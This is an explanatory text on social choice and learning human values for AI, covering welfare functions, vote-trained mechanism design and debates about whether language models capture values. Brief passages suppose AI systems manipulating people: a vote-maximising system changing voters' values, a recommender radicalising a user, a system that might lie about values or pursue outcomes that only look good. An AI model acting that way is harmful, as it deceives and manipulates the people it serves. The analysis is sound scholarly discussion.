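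A fairly crude comparison between people is enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. If we can say who is worse off than whom, but not by how much, we can find the worst-off person under each policy and prefer the policy whose worst-off person fares better. This rule always yields a ranking, agrees with unanimous preferences, has no dictator and considers only the two policies being compared. If we can also compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, we can add them up. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award points out that economists who refused to make such comparisons had been unable to say anything useful about inequality.

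Another way around Arrow's theorem is to have everyone grade each policy as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and then rank the policies by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a similar impossibility result holds if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. The method depends on one person's "good" marking roughly the same level as another's, which is already a comparison between people. A system trained on ratings relies on the same assumption whenever it averages them.

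Someone must also decide what to compare. Sen doubts that happiness or satisfied desire is always the right measure, because deprived people learn to want less. John Rawls proposed comparing the general-purpose resources people have, such as income. Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do and be, since a disabled person may need more income than others to live equally well. A survey could measure all three, and a housebound pensioner who has grown used to her isolation might score high on happiness, average on resources and low on what she is able to do and be. More data wouldn't show which measure a government should use.

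### A family of welfare functions

Even when welfare is comparable, there are many ways to combine it. One family of rules, the weighted power means, covers the best-known ones. For *d* people,

*M* = (*w*₁*u*₁^*p* + *w*₂*u*₂^*p* + … + *w_d* *u_d*^*p*)^1/*p*

Here *u*₁ is the first person's welfare, a positive number, and *w*₁ is her weight. The weights add up to 1. The exponent *p* sets how the rule treats inequality.

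At *p* = 1 the formula is a weighted average, so ranking policies by it is utilitarian. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches a product, *u*₁^*w*₁ × *u*₂^*w*₂ × …, which economists call Nash welfare. This product falls towards zero if anyone's welfare does. As *p* becomes more negative, the score approaches the welfare of the worst-off person, and the weights stop mattering. Exponents above 1 favour concentrating welfare on a few people. The table gives scores for three outcomes when Mia and Omar have equal weights, treating a welfare of 0 as the limit of very small positive numbers.

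| Outcome (Mia, Omar) | Utilitarian, *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | Nash, *p* = 0 | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues chose this family partly because earlier work had derived it from a set of axioms. One axiom is that raising somebody's welfare should never lower the score. Another is that changing the unit used for everybody's welfare, as when we switch from pounds to pence, should not change the ranking. The choice also makes learning feasible, because an analyst has to find only a single exponent and one weight per person.

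### Learning from an official's decisions

Few officials could write down a welfare function, but officials often make decisions that help some people and hurt others. Pardeshi and colleagues use American health officials in the Covid-19 pandemic as their motivating example. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people and arguably did much less for pupils and parents. The researchers assume that the officials were acting in the public interest and ask which welfare function they were at least roughly maximising.

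The method starts from an estimate of how well each person would fare under each option. The analyst also needs the official either to give each option a numerical score for social welfare or just to choose between pairs of options, as officials do in practice. The algorithm tries a range of exponents and, for each one, adjusts the weights to fit her scores or choices as closely as it can.

The number of examples needed depends mainly on whether the analyst already knows the weights, for instance because she assumes that everyone counts equally. If she does, she only has to learn the exponent. The number of examples then doesn't grow with the population if the official gives numerical scores, and grows with the logarithm of the population if the official chooses between pairs. If the analyst must learn the weights too, the bound on the number of examples grows slightly faster than the population.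 If the number needed follows these bounds, going from 18 people to 100 million would multiply the choices required by about six with known weights and by about 35 million with unknown ones. An analyst studying a whole country would therefore have to sort people into a few groups and give everyone in a group the same weight, and the result would depend on how she drew the groups.

Careless choices increase the number of examples needed. If the official picks the option she considers worse in a random quarter of cases, learning takes about four times as many examples as it would if she never did. If she does so in 40 per cent of cases, it takes about 25 times as many.

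Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm with data from an American nonprofit that sends donated food to hundreds of recipient organisations. An earlier project had estimated how much each of 18 people, including donors, volunteers, recipients and staff, valued sending a donation to each organisation. The estimates used eight features, such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers picked an exponent and random weights, used them to simulate an official's scores and choices, and added noise. They then checked whether the algorithm could recover the exponent and weights.

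The algorithm came closer to the true rule as the examples became more numerous and less noisy. The exponent was harder to recover from choices between pairs, where the researchers had set it to −1.62. They suggest that changing a negative exponent has less effect on how well the model fits. This is plausible because strongly negative exponents all come close to the worst-off rule and so usually lead to the same choices. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm works when a power mean really did produce the decisions, but it used no real official's decisions, so it doesn't show what rule the nonprofit or anyone else follows.

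### What one choice reveals

Suppose an official, Dana, gives Mia and Omar equal weight and chooses (1, 1) over (3, 0). Her choice limits what her exponent *p* can be. If *p* is positive, the unequal outcome scores 3 × (1/2)^(1/*p*) and the equal one scores 1. The equal outcome scores higher only if 3^*p* is less than 2, which means that *p* is below about 0.63. If *p* is zero or negative, the unequal outcome scores 0, so the equal one still scores higher. Dana therefore can't be a utilitarian who counts the two equally, because a utilitarian's exponent is 1.

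She could still be a utilitarian who counts them unequally. If Mia's share of the total weight is *w*, the outcome (3, 0) scores 3*w* and (1, 1) scores 1, so she would choose (1, 1) whenever *w* is less than a third. Her choice may therefore reflect a concern for equality or just that she cares less about Mia.

Offering Dana a choice between (0, 3) and (1, 1) can distinguish the two explanations. If she has equal weights and an exponent below 0.63, she picks (1, 1) again. If she is the utilitarian who neglects Mia, Omar has more than two thirds of the weight, so (0, 3) scores more than 2 and she picks it. If Dana picks (1, 1) both times, her exponent is below 0.63 whatever her weights are. For a positive exponent *p*, her first choice implies that Mia's weight times 3^*p* is less than 1, and her second implies the same for Omar's weight. The weights sum to 1, so adding the two inequalities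 gives 3^*p* < 2.

But the figure of 0.63 depends on where the welfare scale starts. An analyst might decide that a life scored at 0 was actually tolerable, and add one unit to every number. Dana's first decision would then be a choice of (2, 2) over (4, 1). A utilitarian with equal weights would still prefer the unequal outcome by the same margin, but the Nash rule would now score both outcomes at 2. With equal weights, the same decision by Dana would therefore imply an exponent below 0.

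Stretching one person's scale causes a problem that no number of choices can solve. If we multiply Mia's welfare by *c*, her part of the formula becomes

*w*₁(*cu*₁)^*p* = (*w*₁*c*^*p*)*u*₁^*p*

Dana's ranking therefore changes exactly as it would if we had left Mia's welfare alone, multiplied her weight by *c*^*p*, and then rescaled both weights to add up to 1. Suppose one utilitarian official gives Mia a sixth of the weight and Omar five sixths, while another weights them equally but believes that Mia gets only a fifth as much out of everything as the records suggest. They agree in every possible case, so we can't tell from their decisions which official gives Mia less weight and which believes she benefits less.

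The same is true of the school closure, in which sixty people each lose one unit and forty vulnerable people each gain three. A utilitarian official who keeps the schools open may count a vulnerable person's unit as less than half of anyone else's. Or she may count everyone equally but believe that each vulnerable person would gain less than 1.5 units. Many people would call her unjust in the first case, but in the second she has only made a different estimate, which might be right.

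The exponent *p* determines how a difference in welfare scales can be mistaken for a difference in weights. If *p* is −1, dividing Mia's welfare by five multiplies her effective weight by five, so an official who thinks Mia gets little out of life looks like one who gives her special priority. The Nash rule avoids this problem because stretching Mia's scale multiplies every outcome's score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The analyst can then learn the weights without knowing how the scales compare.

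Better evidence about Mia could set the scale for her welfare without relying on Dana's decisions. For example, doctors can measure how ill she is, and researchers can ask her how she lives. But they would still have to decide which measurements mean that her welfare equals Omar's, the comparison the analyst hoped to infer from Dana's decisions.

### One official's rule

Suppose the analyst gets the scales right and learns that Dana weights everyone equally and has an exponent of 0.3. Knowing this could help voters predict her decisions, or show that she has been neglecting part of the city. Pardeshi and colleagues hope such models will help people understand officials' ideas of fairness, and perhaps imitate successful officials in new situations. But calling an official successful requires a standard for judging her decisions, and the record of those decisions doesn't contain one.

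The result also depends heavily on the assumption that Dana was pursuing the public interest. If she wanted to be re-elected, she would have favoured people who might change their votes, and the algorithm could fit her decisions perfectly while misreading that favour as extra weight on their welfare. If she closed the schools because a forecast exaggerated the danger, an analyst using more accurate figures would credit her with more concern for vulnerable people than she had. The problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise about interpreting Ruth's smoking applies to officials too, since the analyst can't separate Dana's aims from her mistakes using her decisions alone.

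Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitating an official could raise ethical problems if the model is misspecified, and argue that restricting the model to power means reduces that risk because the family rests on reasonable axioms. The restriction does exclude some strange rules, but every power mean judges an outcome only by people's welfare in it, a view that Sen calls welfarism. Dana may have kept the schools open because the city had promised teachers it would, and she thinks a city should keep its promises even if people end up somewhat worse off. The model can't represent a promise, so it would have to fit her decision by giving somebody more weight.

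Studying more officials wouldn't turn a description into a recommendation. If Dana's exponent is 0.3 and her successor's is −2, an exponent halfway between them describes neither, and choosing how to combine them is another problem of social choice. Sen notes a similar regress in comparisons of welfare, where someone has to combine people's opinions if the comparisons are matters of opinion.

Developers can instead choose the rule openly. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward function for each known group, then combine them with a utilitarian, Nash or worst-off rule. In their example, half the population values option A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, and the other half values A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. All three options have the same average value, so the utilitarian rule can't choose among them. The Nash and worst-off rules both pick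 B, which gives each group 0.5. Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as given, and state that choosing the rule is a normative decision.

The example also assumes that one half means the same amount to both sides. If developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn people's comparisons into scores, the gaps between scores reflect how consistently each person answers. Someone who answers carefully will seem to have more at stake than someone who cares just as much but answers in a hurry. Developers who treat the scores as comparable across people are therefore judging whose gain is bigger, even if they think of it as a technical step.

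### Learning several value systems

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that sorts people into groups and learns a separate set of weights for each group, instead of reducing a society to one ranking. The weights apply to values such as safety and comfort, not to people. Each person compares pairs of behaviours several times, saying which is safer, which is more comfortable and which is better overall. The algorithm uses these answers to learn a shared measure of each value and how much each group cares about it.

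The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated people. In one test, 15 firefighters had five ways of weighing professional good practice against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm sorted them into four or five groups, and each group's weights matched its members' preferences in about 97 per cent of new comparisons. In a harder test, 28 car users had 14 ways of weighing speed of arrival, safety and comfort. The algorithm found only four to six groups, but their weights still matched their members' preferences about 91 per cent of the time.

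Merging 14 outlooks into about five makes the society easier to describe but loses some people's views. The number of outlooks left depends on how the researchers score the trade-off between fitting everyone and keeping the groups distinct, and they leave other scoring methods for later work. They also assume that people nearly agree on what each value means. This is reasonable for comfort in a car, but if Gallie is right about fairness, it is wrong for the values people argue about most.

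Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a policy for each group. For a decision that binds everyone, such as a school closure, a government could use their algorithm only to get a clear account of the main positions.

### Objectives that stay uncertain

Comparing people's welfare avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, but other impossibility theorems assume that welfare can be compared. These come from population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that these theorems matter for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives. For example, a system that helps a health service divide its money trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

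The simplest theorem he discusses, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with an example that starts with a thousand people who have excellent lives, at a welfare of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a million people at a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, seems no worse, since the first thousand gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Moving everyone to 2 seems no worse either, because it removes the inequality and nearly everybody gains. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is then clearly better. So just over a million people at 3 are better than the original thousand at 100. Yet many people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Each of these four judgements is plausible, but together they make the ranking of populations circular.

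Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the judgements. Michael Huemer, for instance, accepts that the enormous population with poor lives can be better. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people are so uncertain and divided about it.

He also argues that value learning doesn't avoid the problem, because human supervisors' answers will contain the same conflict. Suppose supervisors compare each neighbouring pair of populations in the example and agree with each of the four judgements 80 per cent of the time. Every population then wins and loses equally often, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives all four the same score. The trained system would treat them as equally good, although its supervisors had a clear opinion about every pair they compared.

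Eckersley proposes letting a system's objective leave comparisons open. In one version, the system may rank an outcome as neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, as Helen does with the closures. He proves that the system has to leave at least two steps of the circle open. If it leaves only one open and the other three hold, those three settle the comparison between the first and last populations the wrong way.

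In the other version, the system gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B. Any complete ranking of the four populations must violate at least one of the four judgements. The probabilities of violating them therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one judgement has a 25 per cent chance or more of being violated. In a longer circle, the minimum falls to one divided by the number of steps.

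These results measure how much uncertainty a consistent system must have, but the system still has to act. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. If each of the four judgements has a 75 per cent chance of being right, which the theorem allows, a system that always moves to the population that is probably better will go round the same circle for ever. Eckersley suggests that a system should act only when one option is ahead of the rest by some margin, and should otherwise ask a person. But that person faces the same four judgements and may be no better at reconciling them.

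### Rankings that survive disagreement

Sen had been working on incomplete comparisons since 1970, and in his lecture he is more optimistic about how useful they are. He says, for example, that we can be confident the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match his feelings precisely with theirs. He concludes that quite limited comparisons between people are often enough to reach a decision.

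An analyst can apply this by allowing a range of exchange rates between people and accepting only the rankings that hold at every rate in the range. In the school example, closure gives the larger total if a unit for a vulnerable person counts more than half as much as a unit for anyone else. People who would set that rate at 0.6, 1 or 3 can all support closure without agreeing on the rate.

Disagreement about the exponent can be harmless in the same way. With equal weights, (2, 2) scores 2 at every exponent, while (3, 0) scores 1.5 at an exponent of 1 and less at lower ones. Utilitarians, supporters of the Nash rule and those who care only about the worst-off person therefore all prefer (2, 2), as does anyone with an exponent in between. A government choosing between these two options doesn't have to find the correct welfare function. All these people would still prefer (2, 2) if Mia's welfare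 counted for more, as long as she had less than two thirds of the weight. With equal weights, (3, 0) scores higher only if the exponent is above about 1.7, and few people would defend a rule that so strongly favours concentrating welfare on one person.

Whether the rules agree about closing the schools depends on how well off people are at the start. Suppose the forty vulnerable people start at a welfare of 2 and the other sixty at 10. Now suppose instead that the vulnerable are comfortable pensioners at 10 and the others are struggling families at 2. Closure brings the same gains and losses in both cases, and everyone has equal weight.

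| | Utilitarian (average) | Nash | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people start worse off, schools open | 6.8 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Vulnerable people start worse off, schools closed | 7.4 | 7.1 | 5 |
| Vulnerable people start better off, schools open | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Vulnerable people start better off, schools closed | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1 |

If the vulnerable start worse off, closing the schools is better at every exponent up to 1, so officials who seemed to disagree about principle can agree once they learn how people live. If the vulnerable start better off, closure raises the average by the same amount but is better only at exponents above about two thirds. Officials who use lower exponents would keep the schools open to protect the struggling families.

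## Training a policy to win a vote

A government that has chosen a welfare function still has to find a policy that scores well on it, which is hard because people change their behaviour when the rules change. If a city taxes overtime heavily, some nurses will stop working overtime. Machine learning researchers have tried two ways of designing policies. In the first, they write down an objective and a system searches for the policy that best achieves it. In the second, the system searches for a policy that people will vote for, which seems to spare the researchers from choosing an objective.

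### A tax policy for a fixed objective

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) took the first approach in *The AI Economist*. They built a computer game in which four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns about twice as much per house as the least skilled. Each worker learns by trial and error how to earn coins without too much effort, while a simulated planner learns to tax them. Ten times in each game, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the workers share the revenue equally.

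The researchers chose the planner's objective, which was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same number and 0 if one worker has them all. The formula looks neutral, but it implies a definite view of whose coins matter. For four workers, it simplifies to

score = 2*x*₁ + (4/3)*x*₂ + (2/3)*x*₃ + 0 × *x*₄

where *x*₁ is what the poorest worker has after tax and *x*₄ is what the richest has. Holdings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 coins score 6.67, and so do holdings of 1, 2, 3 and 14. The richest worker's earnings therefore raise the score only if the planner taxes them and shares them out. The formula also ignores how hard anyone worked.

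In the simulations, the learned policy scored 16 per cent higher than a formula the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which sets tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. Compared with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. It still did well when the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

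Zheng and colleagues also had people play a version of the game online for money, without trading and under a fixed tax schedule taken from the simulations. How the learned schedule compared with the Saez formula depended on the measure. It did about as well on equality times productivity, but it did better than every other schedule tested on the sum of players' utilities, weighted toward poorer players.

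In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained planners on two objectives of this kind. The planners beat the Saez formula on both, by 8 and 12 per cent in one of the simulated worlds. They count it as an advantage that the designer can choose any objective, but this also means that the training can't help anyone decide which one to choose.

A policy can do well on its designers' objective even if few people would accept it. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that the AI Economist's plan taxed extra earnings at more than 50 per cent at every income level, and at up to 80 per cent for lower earners. They doubt that voters would tolerate it.

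### A game about sharing

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) took the second approach. They worried that researchers who choose an objective may impose their own values, so they trained a system at DeepMind to design a rule that people would vote for.

The rule divides the proceeds of an investment game with four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10 depending on the version of the game. When the amounts differ, the player with 10 coins is called the rich player and the others the poor players. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and the rule then divides it among the players.

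Suppose the poor players each receive 4 coins and contribute all of them, while the rich player receives 10 and contributes 5. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide it.

| Rule | Payouts depend on | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, since everyone gets the same | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | The number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
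| Liberal egalitarian | The fraction of her own coins that each player contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes, so she does best by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others contribute. People's contributions fell from round to round. Under the libertarian rule, a player gets back 1.6 coins for each one she contributes, so people contributed more, but the rich player stayed far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example contributes 5 coins and gets back 3.9, so she would have done better to keep them. Poor players quickly learned to contribute, but rich players' contributions stayed flat, which left less for everyone to share.

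### From imitation players to an election

Training a system by trial and error takes millions of games, far too many to play with people, so Koster and colleagues first made imitation players. They trained a neural network on records from about 4,000 earlier participants to predict a player's next contribution from what everyone had contributed and received so far.

The imitation players also had to vote. The earlier games had shown that people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they started with, so the researchers gave the imitation players a formula based on this:

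P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.4*d*^)

Here *d* is how much more the player received under rule A than under rule B over ten rounds, divided by the number of coins she receives each round. If *d* is 1, she votes for A with a probability of 80 per cent. A player who receives 4 coins a round needs four extra coins to reach that point, and one who receives 10 needs ten. When the vote is close, a coin therefore wins more support if it goes to a poor player. Like the AI Economist's objective, the formula favours the poor, but the researchers based it on how people had voted.

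A second network then learned a rule for dividing the fund. In each round, its inputs were what each player had received and contributed, and its output was each player's share. It was trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament decided by imitation voters. The researchers adjusted the network 10,000 times to increase its expected number of votes, each time simulating 512 games under its rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule.

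New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. A lottery chose the rule for a final four rounds, with each rule's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This is equivalent to picking one voter at random and following her choice, so nobody had a reason to vote dishonestly. The researchers added the new data to the old and repeated the process to improve the rule.

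### How the learned rule fared

The learned rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian one. It rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which allowed for unequal starting points. But it treated free riders harshly, giving almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It beat every rival rule overall.

| Rival | Share of votes for the learned rule |
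|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on perfectly self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

These figures are from the journal version. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), has the same figures except the last, which is 63.3 per cent in its main text. Both papers report 951 votes out of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the preprint's breakdown by starting coins adds up to 1,768 votes, which would make the share 53.8 per cent.

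Both papers report no reliable difference in popularity between the learned rule and the liberal egalitarian rule under the greatest inequality, where the learned rule won 47.4 per cent of the votes. That figure combines games in which poor players received 2 coins with games in which they received 4. In the 2-coin games alone, the learned rule won 162 of 372 votes, or 43.5 per cent, so it may have been less popular than the liberal egalitarian rule there. But players in the same group shared the same experience, so these votes are weaker evidence than votes from 372 people who had played separately.

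The fourth comparison tested whether the system needed data about people. The researchers trained another rule on simulated players who learned to maximise their own returns. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid mainly the poor players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less, so even poor players had reason to dislike it. When everyone started with 10 coins, this rule was about as popular as the one trained with data about people.

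The human referees were 61 people who had played the game before. They trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won, in games where poor players received 4 coins. They tended to give too little to poor players who contributed generously. Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong test because they had a lifetime's experience of fairness. However, the referees had only three full practice games, while the network had trained on about five million games under its own rule.

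### What the system learned

The system learned a new rule without anyone specifying how much equality was worth. Koster and colleagues still chose its objective, which was to win as many votes as possible, though they say their approach relieves researchers of the burden of choosing one. They also chose the voters (online workers in Britain and the United States), the stakes (at most £8 for about half an hour) and the rival rules. They acknowledge in the preprint that people keep some control over the result by choosing the rivals. A different electorate or set of rivals could have led to a different rule.

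Players voted after trying both rules, so they had little reason to disagree about what each rule would do. Their answers to questions after the vote showed that their choices depended most on which rule they thought would leave them better off, although their opinions about fairness and what was good for the group also predicted their votes. The elections therefore measured mainly people's interests. The learned rule resembles a good bargain, in which the rich player gets enough to keep her contributing and the poor players get a large share of the proceeds. Finding such a bargain is useful, but it doesn't show what the players would think fair if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor.

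The result shows what a society should aim for only if one already believes that a just rule is whatever people choose after trying the alternatives. The players voted on how to divide the fund, but not on whether a majority should decide.

### When the losers are few

A system trained to win votes can do well by concentrating heavy losses on a few people. Suppose a rule leaves one player worse off than a rival rule would, by three times her coins per round. Under the voting formula, her chance of voting for it falls from 50 to 1.5 per cent, so the rule loses about half a vote. If three players with equal starting coins each lose a third as much, their chances each fall to 20 per cent and the rule loses about 0.9 of a vote. The total loss is the same, but the rule loses about half as many votes when one player bears all of it.

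The rich player had some protection against this because she could stop contributing coins that the others wanted. Most minorities have less to withhold: the forty vulnerable people in the school-closure example would lose the vote and have nothing comparable to bargain with.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority". They think it is less serious in their game, where the outnumbered player is also the richest, and they suggest adding safeguards to the objective, just as laws often protect minorities. Majorities sometimes vote for such laws, but training a system only on who won more votes doesn't show it which losses a majority shouldn't be allowed to impose, so somebody has to supply the safeguards.

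### From coins to liberty and tradition

Some of the game's lessons probably apply elsewhere. People dislike free riders in many settings, and a rule that drives away the biggest contributor will often hurt everyone. But the contested goal is unusually simple in the game, because all the players want more coins and can see how many they have.

The experiment also removed much of what people disagree about in arguments over tax. The researchers decided at random who would be rich, so no player could claim to have earned her ten coins. A libertarian may care less about the size of the payout than about how people got their money and whether anyone may take it from them. Such a person could do worse under the libertarian rule and still think it just. The imitation voters could not represent this view, since their votes depended only on what they received.

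Tradition is harder still to study this way. People may value a custom because their grandparents kept it, and no rule in a half-hour game has that kind of history. Voters also can't usually try two policies under the same conditions, as the players did. A city can't close its schools for eight weeks of an epidemic and then repeat the same weeks with them open. Voters in real elections rely more on descriptions of what policies will do. Koster and colleagues leave open whether their players would have voted differently if someone had explained the rules in words.

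Letting people live under a policy for years before they vote would give them more experience of it, but it could also change what they value. A system trained to win the later vote might then succeed by changing the voters' values, much as the recommender system did when it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### Later designs and simulated electorates

Later work reduced the researchers' influence on the result. Tacchetti and colleagues' method, HCMD-zero, starts with a random rule and needs no rivals designed by researchers. People play two games under the same rule and vote between them. Chance makes the games turn out differently, so the votes give some indication of what people prefer. The researchers train imitation players on these votes, use them to design a better rule, and repeat with new people. After about seven rounds, the learned rule was more popular than strong rivals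 that people had designed.

A series of such victories doesn't necessarily lead to a best rule, because majority votes about dividing money can form a cycle in which rule A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Koster and colleagues found no cycles in their tournament, but it compared only one family of rules and used simulated votes. Researchers using HCMD-zero must also choose the game, the electorate and the way of counting votes.

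Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, returned to a more conventional objective. They trained a system to sustain a shared resource in a game where players receive some of it and decide how much to give back. The system learned to be more generous when the resource was plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who didn't reciprocate. Players gained more in total than they did under simpler policies. The researchers then wrote an explainable rule based on what the system had learned. The rule performed about as well and was more popular with players, so the original objective had evidently left out something they cared about.

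In 2025, other researchers began to replace purpose-built simulated workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives each worker a made-up biography and lets it decide how much to work after seeing its income. A planner, also a language model, proposes tax rates and waits a simulated year for the workers to adapt before changing the rates. The planner achieved about the same social welfare as the best version of the Saez formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner did better than the Saez formula and two other tax systems by raising equality without much loss of productivity.

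Language models make it easy to create varied populations and see how they respond to a new policy. But these comparisons with the Saez formula test only how well the planner can set taxes for simulated workers, not whether real people with the same biographies would work as much, let alone vote the same way.

The Democratic AI preprint tested this more directly by comparing its simpler imitation voters with people. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the imitation voters gave the learned rule between 51 and 52 per cent of the vote at every level of inequality, while people's support ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent. Across all three traditional rules and five levels of inequality, the imitation voters chose the same winner as people in 14 of 15 contests, but this was an easy test because they favoured the learned rule every time. They were poor at predicting how the rule's popularity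 would change with inequality, which a government would need to know before using the rule in a more unequal town.

Tacchetti and colleagues explain that such errors are hard to avoid because researchers need good models of people to design a new rule, but can't see how people behave under that rule until they have designed it. A language model may cope better with an unfamiliar rule because it has learned from much more than one game. The evidence so far gives little reason to assume this, since the older models in Lin and Wei's test usually failed to pick a Reddit community's favourite answer. But those models were predicting a group's opinion, not simulating each member's vote. For now, a simulated electorate seems more useful for weeding out bad policies before a trial with people than for replacing the trial.

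## What language models pick up about values

A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, including sermons, court judgements, advice columns and arguments about closing schools, whereas a system that learns from an election among volunteers has only a few thousand votes. Developers first train the model to predict the next word of such text, then adjust it using people's feedback on its answers. They don't have to give it a theory of what is good. If the model picks up human values during training, a society may not need a separate project to learn its goals, because people could ask the model.

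### The case for asking the model

Matthew Barnett (2023) defended part of this idea in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to align with human interests. One difficulty they stressed was value identification, or finding a function that can tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI told a story about a man who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building. The wish leaves out nearly everything he cares about, and his genie grants it by throwing her out of the building.

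Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already close to being the missing function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He stresses that developers can see GPT-4's answers and could use them as another system's objective, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. In a later restatement, he added that people around 2015 had expected AI systems to follow flawed instructions literally, but language models usually do what the user meant.

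Learning from text also helps a model interpret Ruth's smoking. Her behaviour alone can't show that the cigarette after dinner is a lapse. But people have written a great deal about smokers who want to stop, and they mostly describe such cigarettes as lapses. A model trained on this writing can pick up that normative assumption.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a powerful system to find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the system to prefer those things itself, and that complicated values make this harder because there is more to get right. Barnett answered that he had not disagreed about prediction. He had claimed that people now had a usable function, which MIRI had also described as hard to get.

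Nate Soares, also of MIRI, objected that everyday dilemmas are the wrong test. A model that knows what to do when a woman in labour needs to reach hospital and the car has a flat tyre may still be unable to identify aims that would stay good if a very powerful system pursued them as far as possible. Such a system could also find outcomes that people would rate highly only because they looked good.

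Barnett seems right about ordinary cases, and Soares's objection is about cases that ordinary questions don't cover. But Barnett's standard, agreement with the judgements of ordinary people, has a problem when the goal is contested. If sixty citizens want the schools open and forty want them shut, a function can agree with either group or report the split, but it can't agree with ordinary people as a whole. One reader objected to Barnett that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good. Others replied that a language model would know far more about the situation than a stranger would. That is a good reply when most strangers would give the same answer, but on the school closures the answer would still depend on who was called.

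### Knowing, acting and being right

A model could learn what people value without being disposed to act on it, and even a model that was disposed to act on it might not have learned which side of a dispute is right. Suppose a town asks a model how each parent would vote on closing its schools. If the predictions are correct, the model has learned what the parents want, and the town can confirm this with a ballot. If the town then lets the model run the school timetable, the model might still do something the parents don't want, and the town could find out only by watching what it does.

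Neither test answers the normative question of whether the schools ought to close, however much text from both sides the model has read.

A chatbot's answer that the schools should close may reflect the most common view in its training text, the kind of answer its evaluators tended to like, or an instruction from its developers. Readers often can't tell which, because the word "should" looks the same in each case.

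### The Delphi experiment

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tried to teach a language model moral judgement directly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes their system, Delphi, which takes a short description of an act and returns a judgement such as "it's wrong". The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already specialised in common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations.

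Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8 per cent of examples that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could also respond to small changes of context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labelled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

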